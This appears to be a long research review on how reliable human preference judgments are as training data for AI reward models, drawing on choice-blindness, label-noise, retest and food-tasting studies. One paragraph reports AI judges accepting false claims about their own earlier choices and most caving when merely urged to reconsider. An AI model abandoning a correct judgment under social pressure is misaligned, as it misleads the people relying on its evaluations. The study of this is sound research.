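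*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments designed to find out how often people notice a swap but don't report it. In the first, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which showed them the wrong picture eight times. They reported 56% of the swaps at the time. The researchers then explained the trick, showed them all the pairs and asked which had been swapped. People picked out 83% of the swaps they had not reported, and rarely picked pairs without one. Of the ten people who had reported nothing, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Others had assumed that they had pressed the wrong key. People's pupils, which widen with surprise, were also larger after swaps, including those they didn't report.

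Some people may have worked out which pairs had been swapped afterwards, by looking at a pair and realising that they would never have chosen the picture they had been asked to explain. This would only work if their preferences had stayed the same, so it doesn't support the claim that their choices were arbitrary. Memory clearly mattered too. When the researchers used black-and-white faces in the second experiment, people later identified only 29% of the unreported swaps.

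Trust in the experimenter also affects how many swaps people report. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, interrupted a computer task with a fake error message. An actor posing as a researcher then fixed the problem either confidently or with obvious difficulty. At the next swap, 44% of those who had seen the incompetent researcher said they had chosen the other face, compared with 11% of those who had seen the competent one. The gap had narrowed by the following swap. In a similar experiment with 442 people on Prolific, only a welcome message suggested competence or inexperience, and the effect was smaller and also brief. Participants there who expected incompetence also reported slightly more swaps that hadn't happened. As with "no preference" answers, the results depend partly on how readily people report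 what they notice.

Reluctance to contradict a researcher probably doesn't fully explain why many swaps go unreported. *Magic at the marketplace* points out that the researchers revealed the trick before asking the shoppers a final time, when it was easy to claim they had noticed, and that many people in such studies react with surprise or disbelief. *Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people* (2024) found no difference in detection between 18 autistic adults, who were expected to be less affected by social pressure, and 32 non-autistic adults. But both groups detected so few swaps that a difference would have been hard to see.

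People notice more swaps when they care about the choice. Grassi and colleagues found that people reported more swaps when they were confident in their choice, and they cite a study in which children choosing between familiar chocolate brands caught about 85%. So some of the swaps that Wu's annotators missed probably involved weak preferences. Better evidence is that the annotators agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%, though real differences in taste also lower that figure.

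### Written justifications as a check on labels

A developer might ask annotators to explain their choices, hoping to expose errors in the record. Wu cites one such error, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting it changed the preferred output in nearly half of the examples, and people found the bug only when they inspected the data by hand, months after release.

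Wu's experiment is good evidence that the absence of complaints does not show that labels are correct. If a bug reversed a label and the annotator then saw the wrong output, as in the experiment, explicit objections would reveal about one error in eleven. Comparing each justification with both outputs could raise the share of swaps detected to 43.5%, because another 34.5% of the justifications described the output that the annotator had really chosen. The generic answers would not help, and the 21% in the "accepted" group would make the wrong label look well supported.

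These rates might not apply to professional annotation. Platforms often keep both outputs on the screen, which should make a swap easier to spot. Wu also classified justifications only from swapped trials, so it is unclear how often a justification for a correct label would seem to describe the rejected output. Without that figure, a developer can't tell how many correct labels the check would wrongly flag.

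Wu tested AI judges by telling fifteen models that they had chosen the output they had in fact rejected. Nine of them almost never accepted the false report, but they could still consult their original explanation in the conversation. When the first answer was a label with no explanation, one of the nine, DeepSeek-R1, accepted the false report 52% of the time, up from 1.5%, although six models still rejected nearly every false report. Most models also gave in when Wu stated their choice correctly but urged them to reconsider it, with a median rate of 91% among the thirteen that took this test properly. An AI judge's willingness to defend a label is therefore poor evidence that the label was right.

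### What wrong labels do to a reward model

To find out how much undetected errors would matter, Wu trained reward models on the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF after randomly flipping up to half of the labels. One model had 86 million parameters and the other about 2 billion, both small by current standards. On separate test pairs, Wu measured pairwise accuracy, which is how often the model gives the higher score to the output the annotator chose, and the reward margin, which is the average amount by which the chosen output's score exceeds the other's.

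Flipping about 16% of the labels halved the margin in the smaller model, and flipping about 33% halved it in the larger one. Accuracy in the smaller model fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were flipped and by 4.5 points when 30% were, and it did not reach chance until 50% were.

The Bradley–Terry formula predicts most of this. If a developer flips 22% of the labels at random, an 80:20 split in favour of output A becomes about 67:33, and the learned score gap roughly halves, from 1.39 to 0.70. A still scores higher until half the labels are flipped. The larger the gap, the fewer flips it takes to halve it, but no gap needs more than 25%. The larger model therefore held up better than the formula predicts, and Wu suggests that its size helped.

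A smaller margin is therefore not a fault in itself, but stable accuracy can hide real changes. With 10% of the labels flipped, the smaller model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by less than one point because most of these reversals cancelled out, with some pairs becoming right as others became wrong. (Some would probably occur between any two training runs.)

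In other experiments, reward models also tolerated a fair amount of random error, though not always this much. When *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced a quarter of the labels with random ones, about half of which would be right by chance, accuracy on a standard benchmark fell from 84.3% to 80.4%. Models trained by DPO, without a separate reward model, seem more fragile. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), their accuracy fell sharply as the share of flipped labels rose.

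Real errors are unlikely to be random. If people miss swaps mainly when they have little preference, wrong labels will be concentrated among close pairs. Wu therefore also flipped 30% of the labels by choosing either the pairs with the largest margins or those with the smallest. Flipping the clear pairs left the reward margin largely intact, while flipping the close ones nearly eliminated it in both models.

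The usual explanation is that the loss makes each comparison change the model in proportion to the probability the model gave to the answer the annotator rejected. That probability is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.2 when the chosen answer leads by 1.39, and 0.05 when it leads by 3. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, training therefore concentrates on pairs with similar scores. Once the model has learned the clear cases, most of what it still has to learn comes from the close ones, so if those labels are reversed, it learns fine distinctions backwards.

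This can't be the full explanation, because the same formula gives the strongest pull to clear pairs whose labels are flipped. If the model scores one output 3 points higher and the label marks the other as preferred, the pull is 0.95. Perhaps clear pairs often depend on something simple, such as refusing to give out a singer's home address, which enough correctly labelled pairs also teach. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in *When Distance Distracts* that updates also depend on how differently the model represents the two outputs internally, so nearly identical outputs have little influence on training even when the model ranks them wrongly.

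Earlier work on the same dataset also appears to conflict with Wu's result. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models and averaged the gaps between their scores for the two outputs in each pair. In about a quarter of the pairs, the output that the annotator had rejected scored higher on average. Flipping the labels of the pairs where the annotator's choice did worst by this measure improved the reward model. A model trained only on pairs with an average gap near zero learned almost nothing, so flipping those labels should do little harm. Wu doesn't explain how the margins used to pick out close pairs were calculated, so the two results are hard to reconcile. The claim that errors on close pairs do the most damage is plausible but needs another test.

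Wu also used the corrupted models to select outputs. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and the answer each reward model scored highest was then scored by the reward model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had flipped, the less the selection improved on a random pick, and with 50% flipped the improvement disappeared. Yet every corrupted model gave its own selections higher scores as the number of answers to choose from grew. This would happen even if the scores were meaningless, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of four. The scores weren't entirely random, though, since the model trained on half-flipped labels tended to score longer outputs higher. The test measures agreement with the reward model trained on the original labels, not whether people would have liked the answers.

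These results don't show how many labels in a real dataset are wrong. Wu made the swaps after the annotators had chosen, and the swaps changed no labels, so 91% is not an error rate. Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the labels in HH-RLHF were wrong, based on the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators. But if both groups made independent errors equally often, 63% agreement would imply an error rate of about 25%. If the groups had different preferences, many of their disagreements would not be errors. Asking the same annotators again after a delay would help to separate unstable answers from lasting differences in taste.

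## Whether the same person gives the same answer again

The third premise is that an annotator would give the same answer if asked again. Researchers check this by measuring test–retest agreement, which is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question later. Low agreement can mean that people answer partly at random, or that their preferences changed in between. A developer can compensate for randomness by collecting more answers, but those answers will still go out of date if preferences change.

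### Telling noise from change

If someone chooses A over B with a steady probability p, they give the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 68% when p is 0.8. In the Bradley–Terry model, p depends on the gap between the scores of A and B, so agreement does too.

| Score gap | Chance of choosing A | Chance of the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% |
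| 1.39 | 80% | 68% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

If the probability moves from p to q between the two occasions, agreement becomes pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). For someone who starts at 0.8, it falls to 50% if they become indifferent, and to 32% if they come to prefer B as strongly as they once preferred A. Noise alone should produce the same agreement after a month as after an hour, so if agreement keeps falling as the interval grows, preferences have probably changed. (Forgetting can look similar over short intervals, because people who remember their first answer may simply repeat it.)

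This inference gets weaker when p differs between pairs, as it nearly always will. Agreement of 68% could mean that p is 0.8 for every pair. It could also mean that people have firm preferences on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the other 64%, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 is also 0.68. Asking each question two or three times can't separate these cases, because both produce the same share of identical answers. With ten repeats, people should give identical answers on 11% of pairs in the first case and 36% in the second.

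Pairs between which a person is indifferent also hide change. Someone who is indifferent at first and later always chooses A will match their first answer half the time, just as if they had stayed indifferent. If researchers repeat harder pairs after a long interval than after a short one, agreement will be lower at the long interval even if nobody's preferences have changed. The safest design is to repeat the same pairs with the same people at several intervals.

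### Repeated choices between kidney patients

The largest repeated-choice study covered here concerns moral choices. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, showed people pairs of imaginary patients and asked who should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of child dependents and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 pairs. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the facts shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, of whom 132 completed all five.

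Depending on the pair, 6% to 20% of answers differed from the person's own majority answer. Two answers from the same person contradict each other more often than that. Someone who departs from their usual choice 20% of the time (p = 0.8) gives different answers on 32% of repeats, and someone who departs 6% of the time gives different answers on 11%. The measure also makes random answers look more consistent than they are, because a person who chose by coin toss six times would depart from their own majority only about 34% of the time.

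People's answers were most consistent on the two pairs in which seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is more than random noise, because it increased with the difficulty of the pair, the number of facts a person seemed to use and the time they took. But they measure difficulty by the gap between the two patients' Bradley–Terry scores, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts more switching when that gap is small. A person with fixed priorities and a constant amount of noise would therefore also switch more often on the difficult pairs.

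The 6–20% figure pools answers from all the sessions, so it doesn't distinguish noise from changes in preference. To look for change, the researchers fitted a simple model to each person's 60 answers from each session and checked how often two models of the same person agreed on 10,000 random pairs. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, as expected if preferences change. But the correlation between agreement and the time between sessions was only −0.12, so time explained little more than 1% of the variation in agreement. The study was also short, with sessions about two days apart on average and a little over eight days in total for people who completed all five.

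Some of the disagreement between such models comes from fitting them to only 60 answers. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured this in a smaller study with up to ten sessions over two weeks. Models fitted to different sessions from the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs. The researchers then simulated participants who applied one fixed rule without error, and models fitted to those answers agreed on only 89%. So more than half of the disagreement between models of a real person would have appeared even if that person had been perfectly consistent.

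Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining nine points as evidence that people changed how they decided. However, their simulated participants never changed and also answered without noise, and noisy answers would also make the fitted models disagree more. A better control would be a simulated participant with fixed priorities and some randomness in its answers.

Their repeated questions show how much p varies. The main study, with 52 people, measured stability as the share of a person's answers that match their majority answer. Stability was at least 99% on pairs with an obvious answer and 86% to 88% on contested ones, where individuals ranged from 50% to 100%. Carelessness doesn't explain this well. On one contested pair, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they went against their usual choice, compared with 9.1 seconds otherwise. People also had to confirm each choice and went back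 to change it less than 2% of the time, so accidental choices explain few of the reversals.

The best evidence of real change in the larger study comes from a test in which Keswani and colleagues trained a model on one session and used it to predict answers in later ones. If the answers varied only because of noise, the model's error rate should stay level. For three of the four sessions used for training, the error rate rose as more questions went by among the 153 people who were less stable than the median in both their answers and their fitted models. This suggests that some people's preferences drifted within days. It doesn't show how common such drift is, because the researchers chose this group partly for having models that differed from session to session.

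Answering so many questions may itself have caused some of the change. People in the steadier groups gave more weight to their most important fact as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired and putting in less effort, or working out what they thought. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, although the difference matters for deciding whether an AI system should follow people's earlier or later answers.

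### Repeated judgments of AI outputs

Most preference datasets contain few repeats or none, so there is much less evidence about how consistently people judge AI outputs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared two answers to a real question they had asked ChatGPT. One of the answers used personal information they had supplied. Three days later, ten participants judged a total of 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer in 51 (68%). Agreement was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better".

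The formula for steady noise converts these rates to a p of 0.80 overall, 0.85 for strong preferences and 0.71 for slight ones. The formula fits only roughly, because people could also answer "about the same", and the researchers counted a move to that answer as a change. About 18% of all judgments in the study were ties. Someone who answered at random with that share of ties would repeat a preference about 41% of the time, so the slight preferences probably weren't just random answers. The difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance, since one this large would turn up about one time in six even if the true rates were equal. Because everyone came back after the same interval, the study can't show whether the 68% reflects noise or change.

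Test–retest agreement also affects how to judge a reward model. The study's own model predicted strong preferences correctly 72.8% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with themselves, but it may still have had room to improve. A model that always predicted a person's more common answer would be right 85% of the time if p were 0.85 for every pair, but only 74% of the time if the pairs were a mixture of firm preferences and coin tosses. Two answers per pair aren't enough to determine how p varies, so they can't establish how much a model could improve.

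Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for cases where the same annotator had scored two very similar items out of 100. They called the annotator inconsistent when the two scores differed by at least 15 points. This happened in 136 of 683 cases in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). The median annotator was inconsistent in 56% of their own cases in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. Both PRISM percentages can be right only if the more consistent half of the annotators supplied about two-thirds or more of the cases.

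In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the annotator had scored identical outputs to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artifacts (failures of the task, such as misreading) and genuine preferences, which may not have settled yet.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A chatbot's reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
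| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | An output that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | 1 (2%) | An output agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person scored 63 and 85 |

The 57% classed as non-attitudes is a share of the 44 cases that the researchers had selected for a gap of 15 points or more, not of all annotations. They also sorted the cases partly by content. They assume that people have no preference about a greeting, so they count a large gap on a greeting as a non-attitude, but they would probably count the same gap on a political question as a constructed preference. Yet someone whose opinion of the greeting hasn't changed could rate it 50 one time because it is merely adequate and 100 another time because it could hardly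 be better.

In PluriHarms, annotators rated prompts for harmfulness. No prompt was repeated exactly, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores within seven pairs of similar prompts. In the three pairs that asked for the same thing in different words, scores differed by 16 to 30 points in 12.5% of cases and by more than 30 points in 16.7%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request. In the other four pairs, one prompt was more harmful, and annotators rated the less harmful one more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of cases. These figures combine the effect of wording with ordinary inconsistency, so they don't show how consistent people would be if they rated the same prompt twice.

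Annotators in another study were more consistent. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight annotators to rate how similar two outputs were on a scale from 1 to 5, first overall, then in meaning and form. Each annotator saw three pairs a second time with the outputs swapped, which gave 24 repeats for each kind of rating. The annotators gave the same rating 16 times for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and their ratings never changed by more than one point.

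The contrast is smaller than it looks. The repeats in Qiu and colleagues' study came in the same sitting, sometimes only a dozen items later, so people had less time to change their minds or forget their first answer. One step on a five-point scale is also a quarter of its range, more than the 15 points in 100 that Ghafouri and colleagues allowed, so by their standard 5 to 8 of the 24 repeats (21% to 33%) would count as inconsistent. The clearer difference is that nobody in Qiu and colleagues' study jumped from one end of the scale to the other.

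### Is describing steadier than liking?

Qiu and colleagues told annotators to judge only how similar the outputs were, not which was better, so their task was closer to a trained panel's work than to a consumer panel's. If describing is generally steadier than liking, developers could get more reliable data by asking annotators what an output is like and deciding separately which properties to reward.

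Ares and Varela explain that sensory scientists have traditionally thought that untrained consumers can't describe products reliably, and that trained assessors can't measure liking because they have learned to leave out their own preferences. One retest of smells supports the doubt about consumers' descriptions. In *A dataset of laymen olfactory perception for 74 mono-molecular odors*, 60 untrained people rated six odours twice, about a week apart. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.81 for pleasantness but only 0.63 for intensity. In *Characterizing Individual Differences in Sweet Taste Hedonics*, 21 adults retasted sweetened water and vanilla milk, and the correlations for liking were 0.64 to 0.72, somewhat lower than for the pleasantness of odours.

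These correlations depend on how much people differ from one another as well as on how steady each person's answers are. If everyone likes a food about equally, small random changes in their ratings are enough to reorder people and produce a low correlation. That may explain some of the differences between foods. For children in *Do children really eat what they like?*, test–retest reliability ranged from 0.34 for cookies to 0.93 for tomatoes. In *Assessing Food Liking*, it was higher for broccoli than for potato chips or butter. People probably differ more in how much they like tomatoes and broccoli than cookies and chips. Pleasantness ratings could likewise be more reliable than intensity ratings because people disagree more about which smells are nice than about which are strong.

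Liking for familiar foods can also be stable over longer periods. In *Development and Validation of the Food Liking Questionnaire in a French-Canadian Population*, 139 people filled in the same questionnaire twice, about 41 days apart, and the reliability of their total scores for savoury and sweet foods was between 0.75 and 0.90. Adding up answers about many foods cancels out some of the noise in each, so this is weaker evidence that any single answer is stable. The respondents had also been eating these foods for years, whereas an annotator usually sees an output for the first time.

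Descriptions can also be more consistent than preferences. In *MHC-correlated odour preferences in humans and the use of oral contraceptives*, women rated body odours in two sessions. Those using the contraceptive pill rated intensity consistently between sessions but not pleasantness, while women in the control group rated both consistently. The pill users' consistent intensity ratings make it unlikely that they were inattentive or had lost some of their sense of smell. Annotation projects could include a descriptive question for a similar reason, since carelessness is unlikely to explain a change in an annotator's preferences if their descriptions stay the same.

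Descriptions can also be inconsistent for reasons specific to describing. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), one person repeatedly divided ancient texts into passages and labelled the function of each. The divisions were fairly consistent but the labels weren't. In two of the texts, the person rarely marked the same function as starting at the same place in different rounds, and often marked it one piece earlier or later. People may find it easier to repeat a judgment of how similar two texts are than to fit text into categories the same way again. On this evidence, consistency seems to depend less on whether people describe or evaluate than on how clear the question is and how close the alternatives are.

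Annotators who answer consistently may still interpret the question differently from one another. Qiu and colleagues' annotators were most consistent with themselves about meaning, but agreed with each other least about it. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about helpfulness. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean supportive, both will pass a retest, and their disagreement will look like a difference in taste.

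### Does averaging remove the problem?

If people's answers vary at random, a reward model can still learn their preferences because it trains on thousands of judgments. If 100 annotators each choose A with probability 0.8, the share choosing A will usually fall between 72% and 88%. With 10,000 annotators, it will usually fall between 79% and 81%. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference and train on it.

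Pooled judgments can be very reproducible. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected comparisons of ways to place adverts in chatbot answers. The researchers repeatedly split the judgments into random halves and estimated people's preferences from each half. Reliability between the halves was 0.975 when the adverts were labelled and 0.966 when they weren't.

High split-half reliability means that collecting more judgments of the same kind would give nearly the same result. It does not show that the result is unbiased, because both halves share the same interface and the same kind of annotator. For example, if everyone without a preference chose the longer answer, the halves would agree more closely. High reliability also does not show that preferences will last, because both halves come from the same period.

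Ghafouri and colleagues report that more inconsistent annotators tended to give lower harm ratings. In PluriHarms, annotators with above-median inconsistency rated prompts as 13.2 points less harmful, on average, than the others did. Across annotators, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Collecting more judgments from the same mixture of people wouldn't remove a difference like this.

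The rating scale may explain part of the lean, though. Someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 can't be inconsistent by 15 points, but someone who uses the middle of the scale easily can. Some inconsistent annotators may also sincerely hold more permissive views but rate erratically, in which case removing them would make the verdicts stricter but no more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. They found that annotators' demographics, politics and psychological traits hardly predicted their inconsistency, so a developer couldn't use these to screen annotators in advance.

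Averaging also helps less when a system is supposed to serve one person. Boerstler and colleagues note that pooling people's answers may be inappropriate for a decision aid tuned to its user's own moral views. Even for a group, pooling can leave the preferred option unclear. In one contested choice between two patients for a kidney, 53% of all answers favoured one patient, but people went against their own usual choice about 14% of the time, so the researchers doubted that this patient was the group's clear choice.

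### Keeping only the consistent tasters

Food testers sometimes ask people to make the same comparison twice, and analyse only those who give the same answer both times. Mark Moody, of Burke Marketing Research, explained the reasoning with an example. Suppose 250 people compare two recipes for oatmeal, and 55% prefer recipe A. This difference isn't significant, even at the lenient 90% confidence level. Later in the interview they compare the recipes again, and 80 people switch, 40 in each direction.

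Moody assumes that people who switch their answer can't tell the recipes apart and are guessing. Guessers should repeat their answer as often as they change it, so he doubles the 80 who switched and estimates that 160 of the 250 people were guessing. Among the other 90, A wins by 57 to 33. For the statistical test, he drops only the 80 who switched, because nobody can tell which of the consistent people were guessing. Among the remaining 170, A wins by 97 to 73, which is significant at the 90% level.

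The 170 consistent people are 68% of the sample, and this figure is ambiguous in the same way as any 68% agreement. Moody's numbers also fit a group in which nobody is guessing, such as one where 145 people choose A with probability 0.8 each time and the other 105 choose B with probability 0.8.

| Answers | Number of people | If 90 have firm preferences and 160 guess | If 145 lean to A and 105 lean to B |
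|---|---|---|---|
| A both times | 97 | 57 + 40 | 93 + 4 |
| B both times | 73 | 33 + 40 | 6 + 67 |
| Switched | 80 | 0 + 80 | 46 + 34 |

If the first reading is right, nearly two-thirds of customers wouldn't notice a change of recipe. If the second is right, everyone has a mild preference and the company might do well to sell both recipes. Two rounds of tasting can't show which reading is correct. Moody also notes that some people may switch deliberately, because they weren't sure of their first choice and want to choose each recipe once. If so, doubling the number of switchers would overestimate the number of guessers.

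Dropping the people who switch can still make a test more sensitive. In 119 past tests, Moody found 13 significant differences that a simpler analysis would have missed. On average, 250 people tested this way were as informative as 375 tested once. But 250 people tasting twice make 500 comparisons, so the method saves money only if finding people costs more than asking them another question. Food companies have to bring in each taster or visit them at home. AI developers pay for large numbers of judgments, so they would usually get more precise scores by showing the same pair to new annotators. They would still need to repeat pairs to learn how consistent each annotator is.

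In *Multiple preference tests can provide more information on consumer preferences*, Wilke, Cochrane and Chambers (2006) had people compare the same two products four times, and many changed their answers. All four tests led to the same basic conclusion, but the percentage preferring each product varied, and the first test didn't always show how strong the preference was. Wilke and colleagues recommend keeping inconsistent answers in the analysis, because leaving them out distorts the pattern of preferences. In the oatmeal example, dropping the people who switched raises A's share from 55% to 57%. The distortion is larger when everyone has the same mild preference. If every taster chose A with probability 0.8 in each of two tests, A would win 94% of the consistent answers.

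Repeating a test can also preserve a bias, if the same bias affects both rounds. *Duo-Trio Difference-Preference Test with Two Replications* reports a study in which 208 consumers received three samples of fermented milk at a time, including a reference that matched one of the other two. In the first round, people tended to prefer whichever sample they had picked as the match. A retest helps with such a bias only if the second round pushes people towards a different product. Similarly, annotators who favour the output on the left will look consistent if the developer shows the outputs in the same positions both times.

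When developers keep only consistent judgments, they can lose much of their data. The memory study's researchers collected 821 usable judgments, but after the retest they trained and tested their reward model on only the 291 with clear preferences. Boerstler and colleagues point out that developers can also lose the most informative judgments, because people waver most on the hardest choices, and those reveal most about how a person weighs one consideration against another. A kidney model that learned only from easy pairs could predict that people favour a patient who is better on nearly every count, but not how many years on the waiting list they would trade for another child dependent.

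## How setting, order and wording change a preference

People can give the same answer twice just because nothing around them has changed. Premise 4 goes further and requires the preference to hold in other settings and when the question is worded differently.

Some preferences should fail this test. Many people prefer soup to salad in January and the reverse in July, which is consistent because the weather affects how good soup is. Someone who prefers whichever cup they tasted first is reacting to the order, which has no bearing on how good either drink is. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that annotators construct preferences from contextual cues. Whether that is a problem depends on whether the cue affects how good the options are.

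One way to sort the cues is to ask whether people would still want them to count once they knew about their influence. A more practical way is to ask whether the cue will be present when people use the product. Winter, for example, returns every year, but the order of the cups exists only in the test. The two criteria can conflict over brand names, which shoppers see whenever they buy something but might prefer to ignore. Developers need to distinguish relevant influences from irrelevant ones so that they can record the former and cancel out the latter.

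### Order and contrast

Tasting one product can change how the next one tastes. Sugar makes the tongue temporarily less sensitive to sugar, so the second of two equally sweet drinks can seem less sweet. People also tend to like the first drink more because they are thirstier when they drink it. And they judge a sample against whatever they have just had, which is called a contrast effect, so the same lemonade can seem sweet after a sour one and bland after a syrupy one.

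Testers balance the order, as in ASTM's procedure, so that each product comes first equally often. Suppose that coming first adds 0.5 to a product's Bradley–Terry score. If two drinks are equally good, the one tasted first wins 62% of the time, but with balanced order each drink wins half the comparisons overall. If drink A's true lead over drink B is 1.39, A wins about 87% of comparisons when it comes first and 71% when it comes second. The average is 79%, which corresponds to a lead of 1.31. Balancing the order therefore puts the right product ahead and only slightly understates its lead.

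Balancing the order works only if coming first helps both products equally. A fiery chilli sauce may numb the mouth so that a mild sauce tastes of nothing afterwards, while the mild sauce doesn't change how the fiery one tastes. Suppose people like the two equally, but the mild sauce's score drops by 0.8 when it comes second. The mild sauce would win 50% of comparisons when it came first and 31% when it came second, so the fiery sauce would win about 60% overall. ASTM's panel of 158 people is meant to detect a difference of that size. Waiting and rinsing between samples would help more than balancing the order.

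A reader who has learned the answer from one output may skim the next, much as the aftertaste of one food can affect how the next one tastes. Skimming could lower the rating of a long explanation more than that of a short one. If so, showing the outputs in random order wouldn't fully remove the effect.

Contrast can also build up over a whole session. Range–frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s, predicts how people will rate an item from the other items they judge alongside it:

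J = wR + (1 − w)F

J is the judgment, from 0 to 1. R is the item's position in the range, so an item halfway between the worst and the best gets 0.5. F is the share of the other items it beats. The weight w sets how much R counts compared with F. Suppose w is 0.5 and annotators rate two batches of five outputs whose true quality we know.

| Quality of the outputs in the batch | Output rated | R | F | J |
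|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 40, 60, 100 | 60 | 40/80 = 0.5 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 20, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 60 | 40/80 = 0.5 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 20, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 70 | 50/80 = 0.625 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 0.5625 |

The output worth 60 gets a much higher rating in the first batch, where most of the other outputs are poor, than in the second. Its rating in the first batch is even higher than the rating the output worth 70 gets in the second. A developer who compared ratings across batches would therefore rank these two outputs in the wrong order.

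A direct comparison avoids this mistake because the annotator judges both outputs against the same background. Within a batch, a better output has a higher R and a higher F, so 70 always ranks above 60. If the background raises or lowers both outputs equally, its effect cancels out.

But the background can still change the size of the gap. The outputs worth 60 and 100 are 0.375 apart in the first batch and 0.625 apart in the second. This can change the winner when outputs differ in more than one way. Suppose output A is worth 100 for clarity and output B is worth 60, but B is judged 0.5 higher for warmth. If annotators add the two judgments, they will prefer B by 0.125 after reading the first batch and A by 0.125 after reading the second. Swapping which output appears on the left wouldn't help. Giving every annotator a random mix of outputs would at least stop the same background from favouring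 the same output every time.

### Telling people what they are drinking

Labels are harder to classify than order because they carry information. In *Try it, you'll like it*, Lee, Frederick and Ariely (2006) asked people to compare ordinary beer with "MIT brew", the same beer plus a few drops of balsamic vinegar. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Strange Brew*, nearly 400 customers at two pubs in Cambridge, Massachusetts, took part in three versions of the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned people to hear about the vinegar before tasting, after tasting but before giving a preference, or not at all.

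Williams (2007), in *The Effects of Expectations on Perception*, reports on people who tasted an ordinary beer and one with vinegar added. Of those who were never told about the vinegar, 40% preferred the ordinary beer, so about 60% preferred the one with vinegar. People told before tasting were much less likely to prefer the beer with vinegar, while those told after tasting answered much more like those who were never told. In two of the three versions, people chose which beer they wanted a full glass of, so their answers had consequences.

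The effect depended on when people heard about the vinegar, which suggests that the information changed the tasting itself. If people had simply marked the beer down for containing vinegar, the timing should have made little difference. The information may have changed the flavour they experienced, or they may have paid less attention to a beer they expected to dislike. Williams suggests that some could have gulped it down to avoid tasting the vinegar.

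Williams also points out that the names could have affected the result. People who hadn't yet heard about the vinegar were comparing a familiar beer such as Budweiser with a mysterious "MIT brew", which may have sounded better. In a similar experiment at a free lemonade stand, Williams called both drinks "samples of lemonade", though one contained extra water. Of the 75 people who stated a preference, the share preferring the diluted drink was 50% among those who never heard about the water, 54% among those who heard before tasting and 60% among those who heard afterwards. None of these differences was statistically significant.

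This is only weak evidence against the beer result. With about 25 people in each group, a difference needed to be nearly 30 percentage points to be statistically significant. People also had less reason to expect diluted lemonade to be bad, and a jogger on a hot day might welcome it, whereas 80% of a separate group that Lee and colleagues asked thought vinegar would make beer taste worse.

Either the blind or the informed answer could be the right one to use. The blind answer is better evidence of how much people like the flavour, but customers who order the beer will usually know what is in it. The same question arises in AI comparisons that hide which model wrote each response. Hiding the model's name prevents a famous one from influencing the vote, but users generally know which assistant they are talking to.

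### From a blind tasting to the weekly shop

Setting can change preferences too. *Consumer Misinformation and the Brand Premium* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and Sanders, 2018) compared people's choices in a blind tasting with what they bought afterwards. At tasting tables in five supermarkets in the Chicago area, shoppers tried the store's own version of a cookie, Greek yogurt or ice cream alongside a leading brand. The stores' loyalty cards then recorded their purchases. A more direct test of setting would have the same people rate the same food in a laboratory and at home.

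Before tasting, 81% of the 1,119 participants said the store's products were at least as good as national brands, but only 44% expected to prefer the store's version. In the blind tasting, 73% preferred it. After learning which product they had chosen, 83% said they would buy the store's version next time.

The researchers could match 440 participants to purchases in the category they had tasted. They compared the change in these people's purchases with the change among 16,240 others who had shopped in the same stores on the same days.

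| Time after the tasting | Estimated rise in the store brand's share of purchases, from a base of 8% |
|---|---|
| First week | 15 percentage points |
| Rest of the first month | 8 points |
| Second to fifth months | 2 points |

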